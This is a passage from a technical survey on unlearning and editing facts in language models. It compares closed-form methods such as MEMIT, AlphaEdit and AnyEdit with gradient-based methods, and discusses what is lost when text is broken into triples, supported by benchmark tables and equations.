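The projection acts on the layer's output, so it removes those directions for every key, including the keys of facts to keep. Deleting $n$ facts can remove up to $n$ of the layer's $d$ output dimensions. If $d$ is 3,000, deleting 50 facts removes less than 2% of them, while deleting 1,000 can remove a third. With 3,000 facts whose values point in unrelated directions, $P$ would be zero, and so would the layer's output for every input. This equation therefore can't handle a list like the Wikipedia one.

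Lin and colleagues' measurements on Llama-3.2 fit the argument. They score deletion by the average probability the model gives the old answer. On CounterFact, this was 0.4% after 50 deletions but 6.7% after 1,000. The score on neighbouring facts fell from 20.6% in the unedited model to 12.2%. On zsRE, after 1,000 deletions, the score was 20.7% for the deleted facts and 20.5% for their neighbours, so the method had suppressed both about equally.

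Removing the old value is also less effective than replacing it. When Lin and colleagues deleted 50 zsRE facts from Llama-3.1 without a neutral target, the old answers kept a probability of 36.0%, compared with 32.7% when they included one. The choice of target hardly mattered. On CounterFact with Llama-3.2, "Hello." worked as well as the end-of-text marker.

The choice of layers was also less principled than the theory behind these methods suggests. Lin and colleagues repeated the noise-and-restore experiment from the ROME paper and found that, in the Llama models, the MLPs at the last subject token mattered most in the early layers. Editing those layers damaged the models' general abilities, so the researchers edited middle layers, where the last token of the prompt had its strongest effect. They still computed the keys from the subject.

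Lin and colleagues developed a variant, ZeroUnlearn-GD, for longer lists. It adds a matrix to $W$, as MEMIT does, and protects the sampled keys with a projection like AlphaEdit's. It penalises any component along the old values instead of forcing it to zero, so the list no longer uses up output dimensions. They also derive a closed-form solution for this variant, but computing it their way requires inverting a matrix with $d^2$ rows, which takes on the order of $d^6$ operations. For $d = 3{,}000$, storing that matrix would take hundreds of terabytes. They use gradient descent instead, which leads to the same minimum because the objective is convex.

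This obstacle is avoidable because the matrices in the equation are symmetric and the two on the key side share their eigenvectors. A change of basis would therefore split the problem into separate one-variable equations, and the whole solution would take about as much compute as an ordinary matrix inversion. The real limit on long lists is the multiplicative form, which gives up output dimensions to secure its guarantee about the old values.

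Deleting 1,000 facts from Llama-3.1 gave these results:

| Measure | Unedited | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | ZeroUnlearn-GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, deleted facts | 27.7% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| CounterFact, neighbouring facts | 23.4% | 19.5% | 15.5% | 13.3% |
| zsRE, deleted facts | 40.7% | 34.6% | 33.5% | 31.4% |
| zsRE, neighbouring facts | 31.6% | 31.5% | 30.6% | 29.6% |
| MQuAKE, deleted facts | 64.9% | 29.9% | 29.7% | 27.5% |

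MQuAKE's questions each require several facts in a row, so Lin and colleagues split them into single-fact questions. On CounterFact, deletion was complete by this score, but neighbouring facts lost more than two-fifths of their score. On zsRE, the old answers kept over three-quarters of their probability. The gains over AlphaEdit are modest, and on Qwen-3 they disappeared for two of the three benchmarks. In a further test on RWKU, a benchmark for deleting real-world knowledge, the closed-form version only reduced Llama-3.2's score on the first level from 39.7% to 35.7%.

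### What the scores measure

In the LaW experiments, a model counts as knowing a fact if the object appears in the first ten tokens it writes after the prompt. The prompt comes from the same triple used for the deletion. Before editing each layer, LaW also runs the model to find which facts it still answers, and concentrates on those. Without this step, GPT-2 XL still answered 24.0% of the known Wikipedia facts after deletion, instead of 19.3%. The check is sensible, but it means that prompts like those in the final test guide the deletion.

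An answer can pass this test in several ways. In one published example, the model has to name the language that Yago Fernando da Silva speaks and writes. The right answer is Portuguese, but after LaW the model continued with "iban chat". That counts as a deletion, and so would "the language of Lisbon", or "Portuguese" as the eleventh token. The test also determines which facts need deleting. If a model could name James Gobbo's residence only in reply to a different wording, the fact would count as unknown and stay in the model.

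The paraphrase tests, which cover zsRE and CounterFact but not the Wikipedia list, partly show whether deletion carries over to reworded prompts. On zsRE it carried over well: GPT-J answered 69.7% of the reworded prompts before deletion, 2.3% after MEMIT and 0.4% after LaW. On CounterFact it answered 50.6% before deletion, 26.2% after MEMIT and 14.9% after LaW. Because rewording alone had already halved the model's answers on CounterFact, the fair comparison is with 50.6%. About half of those answers survived MEMIT and about three in ten survived LaW, considerably more than the original prompts suggested. Free-form questions are a harder test because they can ask for a fact without using the list's relation.

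Lin and colleagues' score detects when an answer has become less likely without disappearing, which a ten-token test can miss. However, it averages over facts that the model may never have known, so a low score does not always mean there was much to delete. Because the scores are measured differently, Lin and colleagues' 31.4% on zsRE and LaW's 0.5% do not show which method deletes better. *KnowledgeSmith* describes evaluation of editing and unlearning as "insufficient, isolated, and small-scale", and these incompatible scores support at least the description "isolated".

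All of these tests require a request with a subject, a relation and an object. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that deleting knowledge "in pure text where no triplets are available might be more challenging". LaW's formula would work with a key from the end of any sentence. But LaW starts from the MEMIT solution, which requires a subject, and the check before each layer requires an object.

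## What is lost when a passage of text is broken into triples?

One way to handle a request to delete the knowledge in a passage of text is to turn the passage into triples and edit those. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists this as one family of methods for editing with free text, alongside others that work from the text itself. Most tests of this approach concern insertion, where it works badly. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AKEW*, found that MEMIT could insert a single curated triple into GPT-J 99.49% of the time, but only 16.31% of the time with triples that ChatGPT had extracted from a paragraph stating the same fact. Extraction drops some of the information, but most of the failures seem to happen during editing, because one paragraph yields many triples about the same subject.

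### A paragraph about Ana

Suppose a local newspaper once printed this about Ana:

> Ana ran the corner bakery from 2012 to 2019. She and her cousin Carla then sold it to Delmar Foods for €200,000 because Ana's health was failing. She has never faced fraud charges, though a former employee reportedly accused her of fraud. She may now live in Porto.

Splitting it by hand might give:

- (Ana, ran, the corner bakery)
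- (Ana, sold, the corner bakery)
- (Carla, sold, the corner bakery)
- (Delmar Foods, bought, the corner bakery)
- (the corner bakery, sale price, €200,000)
- (Ana, state of health, failing)
- (a former employee, accused, Ana)
- (Ana, lives in, Porto)

The triples include the names, the price and the city but not the years, because a triple has no slot for qualifiers. One could write (Ana, ran the corner bakery until, 2019), but then the bakery is part of the relation, and deleting this triple would suppress the year but not the fact that she ran the bakery. Wu and colleagues used Wikidata's qualifiers to find facts that had changed, but the triple they insert, (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak), has no dates.

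The sale involves two sellers, a buyer, a business and a price. *Towards a format for describing networks / 1. Networks and knowledge graphs* (2025) explains that a triple corresponds to a logical statement with two arguments, and a longer statement fits this form only if several of its arguments become a single object. A database can do this by giving the sale its own identifier. A locate-and-edit method can't make much use of that, since it reads the key from the subject's name and people don't use such identifiers when they ask a model about a sale. Splitting the sale into separate triples, as above, loses the information that they describe one event. *PropRAG* (2025), which presents a text retrieval system for language models, keeps whole sentences instead of triples for this reason.

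Negation and doubt are hard to express in a bare triple because it is an assertion. "She may now live in Porto" has become a statement that she does. The sentence about fraud charges would give the false triple (Ana, faced, fraud charges) unless the relation included "never". The word "not" is also ambiguous. *Three Types of Negation of Triple and its Elements* (2026) distinguishes three negations of (Beijing, temperature, cold), in which the last element becomes "not cold", "hot" or "warm", and proposes an extended triple to handle them.

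If a triple drops the word "never" from a passage, the deletion list gains a claim that the model may not have learned. Trying to delete such a claim can damage the model's other knowledge, at least with gradient-based deletion. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted facts about 20 invented authors by training a model to make the answers less likely. When the request covered only facts the model had learned, the probability it gave to the right answers about other authors fell from 0.995 to 0.658. When the request also included an equal number of facts the model had never seen, that probability fell to 0.412.

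Cause and order connect one statement to another, so a triple that recorded them would need another triple as its subject or object. The list includes Ana's failing health and the sale, but not that the first led to the second. Extraction instructions may even exclude such links. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o converted descriptions of events into triples, and the prompt required each triple to express a complete fact that did not depend on any other.

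Breaking a passage into triples discards its wording. For a publisher this is the main loss, because copyright generally protects the way a text is written and not the facts it reports. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MULFE*, measured the effect for insertion, using GPT-J and short Wikipedia-style texts. They used perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty and rises as its predictions get worse. Perplexity was 17.62 before editing, 17.64 after MEMIT had inserted facts taken from each text, and 1.00 after fine-tuning on the text itself. Inserting the facts did not help the model reproduce the sentences. Deleting the facts might therefore leave a memorised article about as easy to reproduce as before, though the experiment tested only insertion.

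### What automatic extraction misses

A program has to split long documents into triples, and it makes mistakes that a careful person would not. *Beyond Chunks and Graphs* (2025) lists triples with small errors, single facts split over several triples, invented triples, uninformative triples, and key facts that never become triples.

*KGGen* (2025) introduced MINE, a test of how much of a text's information is preserved in triples. Each article in the test has 15 manually checked facts, and the score is the share of those facts that the extracted triples convey. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (2026), the best system recovered about 71% of the facts, roughly five percentage points more than KGGen. That is good enough for many search tools, but a deletion list made from those triples would omit the other 29% of the facts, and the model would keep them.

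### The same fact in three forms

AKEW supplies each fact as a single triple, as free text, and as all the triples extracted from that text, which separates the effect of the input's form from the difficulty of the fact. Two of its three data sets contain false facts, 975 from CounterFact and 436 from MQuAKE-CF, and ChatGPT wrote a Wikipedia-style paragraph around each one. The third, WikiUpdate, contains 1,067 real changes since April 2021, with text from the opening summaries of Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT also checked whether each text conveyed its fact, and the researchers removed the texts that did not.

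ChatGPT then extracted about 6 triples per text for the false facts and 14 for WikiUpdate. Wu and colleagues did not filter them, arguing that a practical method should be able to insert all the related facts at once and that filtering could remove something valuable.

The table shows how often GPT-J gave the new answer after editing. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. IKE leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new information into the prompt, with examples of how to use it.

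| Method | CounterFact, single triple | CounterFact, free text | CounterFact, extracted triples | WikiUpdate, single triple | WikiUpdate, free text | WikiUpdate, extracted triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.59% | – | 16.72% | 99.63% | – | 2.33% |
| MEMIT | 99.49% | – | 16.31% | 99.81% | – | 2.25% |
| LoRA | 85.95% | 17.85% | 21.23% | 91.47% | 5.16% | 4.22% |
| IKE | 89.64% | 74.15% | 47.08% | 99.06% | 76.10% | 29.43% |

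ROME and MEMIT have no free-text scores because they cannot take free text as input. On MQuAKE-CF, MEMIT's score fell from 81.19% to 11.93%. The pattern was the same on GPT-2 XL and the newer Mistral 7B, where MEMIT's score on CounterFact fell from 80.21% to 10.36%. A fourth model, Vicuna, was used only with the methods that leave the weights unchanged.

### Extraction errors and editing errors

IKE changes no weights, so its results show the effect of extraction alone. Its score on CounterFact fell by 27 points when it received extracted triples instead of the text they came from. Wu and colleagues suggest that missing information is only part of the cause, and that the additional triples also interfere with retrieval. For example, a question about the head of the British government might retrieve Rishi Sunak's date of birth. The effect also varies by method. MeLLo, which splits a question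 into smaller ones and looks up the facts for each, scored 15.54% from free text and 14.97% from triples on GPT-J's multi-step questions. On Vicuna, it did better with triples, scoring 13.28% compared with 4.80% from free text.

The researchers examined 100 failed MEMIT edits from CounterFact by hand. In 22 of them, the triples caused the failure. One text stated that a documentary series called *Nova* first appeared on the History network in 1974, and the extracted object was "the network in 1974", which doesn't identify the network. In the other 78, the triples were adequate, but the edited model still gave the old answer (19 cases) or an irrelevant one (59). If these proportions hold for all of GPT-J's failures, about 18% of the edits failed because they lacked a usable triple, and about 65% failed despite having one.

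Wu and colleagues attribute the second group to the number of related triples in each edit, which the methods "struggle to distinguish". The algebra of the update suggests why. One text gave the mathematician Eli Maor a false birthplace, Portsmouth, and all six triples extracted from it had "Eli Maor" as their subject, so MEMIT had six different values to write for one key. In the earlier example for Ana, two changes to the same key gave a third of their sum; six would give a seventh of theirs. The result is a mixture of his birthplace, his passion for mathematics and his career, with only a small part of the change to his birthplace. After this edit, the model still said that Maor came from Israel. AKEW did not test this explanation directly, which would require editing the same triples separately and then together.

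In WikiUpdate, the extracted triple can also run in the opposite direction from the question. In its example, the question asks who heads the government of the United Kingdom, but the text is a biography of Sunak, and the triple is (Rishi Sunak, has served as, Prime Minister of the United Kingdom). MEMIT stores the edit under Sunak's key, while the question supplies the key for the United Kingdom. Since locate-and-edit methods need a separate edit for each direction of a fact, MEMIT could insert this triple perfectly and the model could still answer wrongly. A model that has the sentence in its prompt can use the fact in either direction, which may partly explain why IKE kept 29.43% on this data set.

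### Reciting, rewording and reasoning

AKEW tests only the one fact being inserted. MULFE also tests the rest of the text, with 2,300 questions on 285 texts of about two sentences each. Level 1 questions remove a fragment of the original text for the model to fill in, level 2 questions ask about the same content in different words, and level 3 questions require reasoning or summarising. For example, one text reports that the Federal Supreme Council elected Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan president of the United Arab Emirates on 13 May 2022, a day after his predecessor died. A level 3 question asks what event led to the election.

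Wang, Cao and colleagues compared four ways of breaking a text into triples for MEMIT. Stanford OpenIE and DocoR extracted triples from sentences. The other two methods generated questions and answers, one directly and the other by writing a question for each name or other entity in the text, and then converted these into triples. Before editing, GPT-J answered 7.17% of all the questions. MEMIT raised this to 9.65% with Stanford OpenIE and to 18.52% with a question for each entity, a gain more than four times as large.

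The next table gives GPT-J's exact-match accuracy, with MEMIT and ROME using their best ways of breaking up the text.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 8.49% | 7.25% | 6.49% | 100.00% |
| MEMIT | 20.41% | 18.02% | 18.13% | 99.66% |
| ROME | 19.95% | 22.09% | 18.97% | 98.07% |
| Fine-tuning on the text | 76.15% | 52.75% | 23.66% | 90.66% |
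| Text in the prompt | 85.32% | 70.33% | 38.74% | 85.34% |

MEMIT and ROME gained about equally at every level, which Wang, Cao and colleagues attribute to the information lost in simplifying the text. Fine-tuning gained far more at level 1 than at level 3. It was weakest on causes, purposes and reversed questions, such as naming a person from a description. A model trained on the full text may therefore still be unable to use the causal links the text contains.

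The locate-and-edit methods did much less damage to unrelated facts. They also held up better as more texts were edited at once. When Wang, Cao and colleagues edited more than 20, MEMIT overtook fine-tuning on the level 3 questions.

AKEW reports worse results from training on free text than Wang, Cao and colleagues do. On CounterFact, ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J scored 2.67% with the text and 21.03% with the extracted triples. Much of the difference between the two studies may come from their settings. Wu and colleagues kept each method's original settings, whereas Wang, Cao and colleagues searched for the settings that worked best while preserving 90% of unrelated knowledge.

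### Events and newer models

He and colleagues repeated the comparison on events, with Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and a version of Llama-3.1 8B trained to reason at length. They gave GPT-4o's triples to methods that change the weights and the original description to methods that use the prompt. The scores cover questions that depend on the new information (portability) and questions whose answers the edit should not change (locality).

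On Llama-3.1, inserting a single event with ROME raised portability from 7.08% to 17.38% but lowered locality from 56.73% to 23.39%. After a sequence of events, both scores were zero. AlphaEdit scored 14.22% on portability and 19.96% on locality after the sequence. The researchers' method, which stores the text and retrieves the relevant part for each question, scored 53.04% and 50.90%. They conclude that changes to the weights cannot capture the relationships between the people and things in an event.

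This comparison doesn't test the weight-editing methods with one curated triple per event, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from the triples. AlphaEdit's portability was no better after a sequence of ordinary single facts from zsRE, at 8.56%. Its locality results give more support to the view that triples cause some of the loss, because it kept 59% of the unedited model's score on zsRE but only 35% on events.

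More recently, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested longer passages in *EvoEdit*. They built a collection of 16,835 texts averaging 142 words and inserted up to 2,000 of them in sequence. They scored the model's answers with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. Before editing, LLaMA-3 scored 36.20 on questions about the first 100 texts. After editing, it scored 36.36 with MEMIT, 39.49 with AlphaEdit and 59.85 with fine-tuning on the raw text. After 2,000 texts, MEMIT had fallen to 15.08 and AlphaEdit to 19.09, while fine-tuning scored 60.42. Cao and colleagues say that triples miss the relationships between facts and that extraction tools produce several triples for the same subject. However, they used Stanford OpenIE, which gave MEMIT its worst results in MULFE, so a better extractor might have narrowed the gap.

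All of these tests involved inserting knowledge into models with at most about 8 billion parameters, released between 2019 and early 2025. Repeat tests on newer models showed no sign that the problem has gone away.

### How much of this applies to deletion

A missing triple matters at least as much in deletion as in editing, because the fact stays in the model. The editing errors are harder to apply to deletion, because more than half of the MEMIT failures that Wu and colleagues examined were irrelevant answers, which a deletion test would count as successes. After MEMIT inserted the triples from a text that placed the founding of Aerosvit Airlines in Paris, the model answered "1992" when asked where the airline was formed. This is a failed insertion, but it would pass as a deletion of the old answer, Kiev. The edit might also have damaged everything else the model had learned about the airline,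 but AKEW did not check facts outside the edit.

Triples that share a subject may also conflict less in deletion, since one refusal can serve them all. Li and colleagues apply this idea by joining several questions into one with a single refusal. They report that this made ROME and MEMIT work well on longer deletion lists, where both methods had previously broken the model. Their lists consist of separate questions and answers, so the result doesn't cover facts extracted from a passage. A direct test would use a closed-form method to delete the triples extracted from a memorised article, then check whether the model can still produce the article's facts or its wording.

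The closest deletion experiments use gradients. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) has the model list triples about the target, turns them back into sentences, and trains on those sentences. Because the target is the subject of every triple, the list leaves out facts in which the target is the object, much as a biography of Sunak gives no triple with the United Kingdom as its subject.

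Kim and colleagues also prompt the model for facts about a person, and GPT-4o turns the answers into triples. They found plain triples too coarse, so they split a triple if its object has several parts and add two fields if the object has details of its own. For example, a triple about an author and a book can become a five-part record that includes "publication year" and the year. They tested the lists on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, by training the model to make the listed answers less likely. After deletion, the overlap between the model's output and the right answers was 0.374 for the targeted authors and 0.847 for the others. Without the step that adds the extra fields, the scores were 0.483 and 0.562, so the longer records improved deletion and preserved more of the other knowledge. With passages written by the model instead of structured records, the scores were 0.592 and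 0.380. ROME and MEMIT could not use a five-part record as it stands.

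## Can a closed-form update take free text directly?

A closed-form update can take free text if the editor reads the key at the end of the text instead of at a subject, as the method AnyEdit does. Using MEMIT's equation for the final step, AnyEdit can make a model with 8 billion parameters recite a passage of several sentences almost word for word, but the same model answers questions about the passage's details far less well. This gap matters because deletion has to work for every question that could bring out the passage's content.

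### Dropping the subject token

Moving the key is easy but lowers accuracy. In *Everything Is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) inserted triples with ROME and MEMIT, reading the key at either the last subject token or the last token of the question. Reading it at the end of the question cut ROME's success rate from 77.9% to 44.1% and MEMIT's from 74.8% to 37.6%. On reworded questions, ROME's rate fell from 68.4% to 23.6% and MEMIT's from 64.3% to 27.1%.

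Their own method, UnKE, makes up for this by changing more of the model. It runs the question through the first seven layers and takes the hidden state at the question's last token. Like MEMIT, it then uses gradient descent to find a vector $\delta$ that, when added to this state, makes the remaining layers write the whole desired answer. Finally, it trains all the weights of layer 7, including the attention weights, until the layer produces the changed state by itself. The training minimises

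$$\sum_{i}\lVert f_\theta(x_i) - h_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j<n}\lVert f_\theta(q_{\le j}) - h_{q,j} \rVert^2 + \lVert f_\theta(q_{\le n}) - (h_{q,n} + \delta) \rVert^2$$

where $f_\theta$ is layer 7, each $x_i$ is a piece of ordinary text, $q_{\le j}$ is the first $j$ tokens of the question, and each $h$ is the state that the layer produced before the edit. The first sum protects other knowledge, the second keeps the states at the question's earlier tokens as they were, and the last term installs the edit. The middle sum turned out to be essential. Without it, the semantic similarity between the model's answer and the target fell from 99.6 to 21.2 out of 100.

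A closed-form weight update is not feasible for UnKE, as Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *AnyEdit*. UnKE updates a whole layer, and the layer's output is not linear in its weights. MEMIT can solve for its weights directly because the output of the MLP's second matrix is linear in the matrix's entries, so the least-squares problem has an exact solution.

Deng and colleagues built a test set, UnKEBench, of 1,000 questions with long answers that contain false information. They scored recitation with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, on a scale of 0 to 100. On Llama-2 7B, UnKE scored 98.7, against 41.0 for MEMIT and 45.1 for ROME. It scored 77.7 on reworded questions. When they asked about the separate facts in each answer, UnKE scored 42.5, MEMIT scored 26.4, and a model that had the passage in its prompt scored 94.6. So UnKE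 taught the model to recite whole answers, but the model could use fewer than half of the facts in them.

### Editing a passage in chunks

Jiang and colleagues trace the failure of ROME and MEMIT on long texts to the use of one vector for the whole answer. The vector changes the state at a single token, and its influence on later words weakens with distance. In their tests, MEMIT and AlphaEdit got much worse once the desired answer exceeded about 30 tokens. AnyEdit spreads the work over several tokens:

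1. It splits the desired answer $Y$ into chunks $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$, each 40 tokens long for Llama-3.
2. For each chunk, it picks the token just before the chunk begins, which is the last token of the question or of the previous chunk.
3. It feeds in the question $X$ and all the earlier chunks, and searches for the vector that makes the model write the next chunk:
$$\delta_k = \arg\min_{\delta} -\log \mathbb{P}_{h_k+\delta}\left[\,Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1}\,\right]$$
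4. It collects the keys and target values for all the chunks and updates the weights once, with the equation of MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

Gradient descent only finds the vectors, as in ordinary MEMIT, so the weight update is still closed-form. Editing with MEMIT took about 21 seconds per passage, up from 16.

The table gives ROUGE-L scores for Llama-3 8B on UnKEBench. The last column covers short questions about details. For example, one question about a passage on how animals see colours asks how many types of cone cells most humans have.

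| Method | Weight update | Original question | Reworded question | Questions about details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | closed-form | 30.5 | 28.7 | 22.6 |
| AlphaEdit | closed-form | 26.6 | 25.9 | 20.7 |
| UnKE | gradient | 93.3 | 78.4 | 37.9 |
| AnyEdit with MEMIT | closed-form | 93.0 | 85.9 | 41.7 |
| AnyEdit with AlphaEdit | closed-form | 80.9 | 72.2 | 40.6 |
| AnyEdit with UnKE | gradient | 99.7 | 85.8 | 41.5 |

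The paper's main table lists 95.6 for AnyEdit with MEMIT on reworded questions, while its appendix lists 85.9. The appendix figure looks correct, because 95.6 also appears there as the semantic similarity score.

The closed-form version recites about as well as UnKE. But better recitation did not bring a better grasp of the content. Every version of AnyEdit scores about 41 on details, whether its recitation score is 81 or 99.7.

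AnyEdit also needs a question that the passage answers, because it takes the first key from the question's last token. For a newspaper article or a leaked document, someone has to make up that question.

Because all the chunks go into one update, their keys can interfere, just as Ana's two deletions did when they shared a key. Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *AnyEdit++*, derive a limit on the error that the other chunks cause in chunk $j$:

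$$\lVert e_j \rVert \le \sum_{t \ne j} \lVert \delta_t \rVert \cdot \lvert k_t^T A\, k_j \rvert$$

Here $A$ is the inverse of the matrix describing the spread of ordinary keys. The last factor is essentially the whitened similarity that Yan and colleagues used to explain why edits leak to unrelated subjects. Chunks of fixed length often break in the middle of a sentence or formula, and Tian and colleagues found that neighbouring chunks then have similar keys. They instead start each chunk at a token to which the model gave a low probability, and leave the rest of AnyEdit unchanged.

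The gains vary by model. On EditEverything, a collection of mathematics, code, science, news and poetry, the BLEU score with MEMIT's equation rose from 72.6 to 75.0 on Llama-3.1 8B and from 42.3 to 50.1 on Llama-2 7B. FT-UKE, a fine-tuning method in the same paper, reached 99.9 on Llama-3.1. So a closed-form update can store a long text, but not as well as gradient training.

### Nested targets

AnyEdit chooses the vector for the first chunk only by how well the model then writes that chunk. The vector stays in place afterwards and affects everything the model writes later. Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *μKE*, add these later effects to the objective. For chunk $i$ of $N$, their method scores the vector on a series of nested targets, like the dolls in a Matryoshka set: chunk $i$ alone, chunks $i$ and $i+1$ together, and so on to the end of the text:

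$$L(\delta_i) = -\frac{1}{N-i+1}\sum_{j=i}^{N} \lambda_{i,j} \log \mathbb{P}\left[\,Y_i, \dots, Y_j \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{i-1}\,\right]$$

In a text of four chunks, the first chunk appears in all four targets for $\delta_1$ and the last chunk in only one, so $\delta_1$ is optimised mainly for the words right after it. The weights $\lambda$ adjust this balance for each text. If the gradient for a longer target points in a different direction from the gradient for chunk $i$ alone, that target gets a higher weight, because it would otherwise have too little influence on the search. Su and colleagues still optimise the vectors one after another because optimising them together worked less well.

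μKE's final weight update is closed-form if it builds on MEMIT and uses gradient descent if it builds on UnKE. On UnKEBench with Llama-3 8B, the MEMIT version scored 90.2 on BLEU, compared with 77.9 for AnyEdit. On reworded questions, its ROUGE-L score was slightly lower than AnyEdit's (77.6 against 80.5), and the gap was wider on AKEW's passages about CounterFact facts (37.4 against 46.3). The nested objective seems to tie the text more tightly to the exact wording of the question.

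The closed-form versions also did more harm to the model's other abilities. When Su and colleagues tested instruction following under strict scoring, Llama-3 scored 69.5% before editing, 64.2% after AnyEdit and 63.0% after μKE, but stayed at 69% to 70% with the versions that build on UnKE. Su and colleagues edited one passage at a time and left batches and long sequences of edits for future work.

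### What the edited model depends on

A model can recite a passage and still fail to use its facts because it has learned each one together with the words that came before. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, researchers trained Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on AKEW's passages with next-token prediction, as in pretraining. They used only gradient descent, both on the models' own weights and on small added ones. Their questions followed the order of the facts in each passage, and the models remembered later facts less well, with ROUGE scores dropping by as much as 56.0% between the first facts and the last.

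To find out why, they put the original preceding text before each question, after checking that it did not contain the answer. The probability of the right answer then recovered almost completely, even for late facts. The model had stored the facts but needed the earlier text to recall them. Their example is a passage that begins with Lionel Messi's date of birth and later reports that he won the 2022 World Cup. A model trained on it may fail to say what Messi won in 2022 unless the prompt also includes the sentence about his birth.

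They also prove a version of this for a simplified transformer after a single training step. The step ties the new word to the combined representation of everything the model was attending to, not just the relevant word, so the model goes back to its old answer if an irrelevant word is missing from the prompt. The proof assumes just one relevant and one irrelevant word, so it illustrates a mechanism but does not show how large the effect is in a real model.

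Two obvious repairs failed. Training on each sentence separately helped late facts a little but hurt early ones, probably because words such as "he" and "it" lost their referents. Training on paraphrases lowered the scores everywhere. The proposed repair, COIN, adds two penalties to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid \text{all earlier tokens}) \,\big\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{last } k \text{ tokens})\big) + \beta\, \lVert (W - W_0)K_0K_0^T \rVert^2$$

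The first penalty measures how much the model's prediction changes when it can see only the last few tokens, which pushes the model to recall a fact without the distant text. The second discourages weight changes that would affect ordinary keys, and uses the same matrix $K_0K_0^T$ as MEMIT's equation. With fine-tuning, the ROUGE score fell by 41.8% between the first and last facts of a passage. With COIN it fell by 22.9%, so COIN reduced the dependence by almost half. COIN trains by gradient descent and has no closed-form step.

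The same paper tested UnKE and AnyEdit on questions about the passages. These are ROUGE-L scores for Llama-3 8B:

| Method | AKEW, sentences to complete | UnKEBench, questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| UnKE | 19.2 | 17.1 |
| AnyEdit | 19.7 | 13.6 |
| AlphaEdit with extracted triples | 34.7 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the text | 51.8 | 36.0 |
| COIN | 60.2 | 44.5 |

UnKE and AnyEdit barely differ from the unedited model. The researchers suspect that both methods bind the new text to the question used for the edit. Jiang and colleagues' scores on details look better, with AnyEdit nearly doubling MEMIT's, but both sets of results show a wide gap between reciting a passage and answering questions about it.

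AlphaEdit with extracted triples did clearly better here than UnKE and AnyEdit, but worse than COIN or fine-tuning on the text. It may have beaten UnKE and AnyEdit partly because each triple gives the editor a separate prompt, closer to how someone would ask.

### Why reciting is the easier goal

Deletion succeeds only if no prompt brings out the passage's content, whereas insertion counts as a success if one prompt brings out the passage. AnyEdit and μKE mostly solve the problem of long outputs, which deletion hardly has, since a refusal or an end-of-text marker is short. Deletion is difficult because many different inputs lead to the same fact, and these methods are weakest on inputs that differ from the one used for the edit.

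Suppose a model has memorised the newspaper item about Ana. An editor could adapt AnyEdit to make the model stop at the end of each chunk. Someone who typed the opening words might then get nothing more. But starting in the middle of a chunk would produce a key at a different token, and asking "Who bought the corner bakery?" would use none of the edited keys, so the model could still answer "Delmar Foods".

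Context reliance would make this worse. If the edit only takes effect when the earlier text is present, it blocks people who quote the article, but anyone can still get the information by asking directly. The evidence for this effect comes from gradient-based training and doesn't prove that closed-form edits behave the same way, but they probably do to some extent, because a key at the last token depends on all the text before it.

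This dependence on the article's wording may be acceptable to a publisher that only wants to prevent recitation, since anyone trying to extract the article has to supply some of its words. Editing on memorised contexts, which researchers have tried with personal data, depends on wording in the same way. But a model that no longer recites a text may still contain the information in it.

### Deletion tests on ordinary questions

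Some deletion studies start from ordinary questions and answers, which are closer than triples to what users type. ROME and MEMIT still need a subject within each question. When Li and colleagues deleted 40 real-world facts from Llama-2 7B, AlphaEdit was the only one of the three locate-and-edit methods that left the model usable. The table lists these methods' scores, along with results for questions reworded by GPT-4 and for two gradient-based methods. Each score is the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced, which was 0.82 before editing.

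| Method | Deleted facts | Deleted facts, question reworded | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Gradient difference trains the model to get the unwanted answers wrong and the others right. Preference optimisation trains it to prefer "I don't know" to the unwanted answers. AlphaEdit beat both on all three measures, and its deletions mostly survived rewording. This is the best evidence so far that a closed-form deletion can work when people ask in their own words, although a reworded question still asks for the same fact directly. The result was weaker on Mistral 7B, with 0.26 for the deleted facts and 0.66 for the others.

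After AlphaEdit, the model gave the right answers for the deleted facts a probability of 0.35, the same as after GRACE, an editing method that deleted very little. AlphaEdit may therefore have suppressed the answers rather than removed them. However, the model that MEMIT had broken scored 0.82 on this measure, so the figure is hard to interpret.

AlphaEdit also tended to produce stray words such as "times" instead of a refusal. Li and colleagues got better refusals by having the model write one for each question before the edit. Twenty participants then rated AlphaEdit's answers more trustworthy and more relevant to the question.

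### Several questions, one refusal

ROME and MEMIT broke the model because many edits in a row shifted the weights too far. Li and colleagues reduce the number of edits by joining several questions under a single refusal, which they call query merging. With five questions per prompt, 80 facts need only 16 edits.

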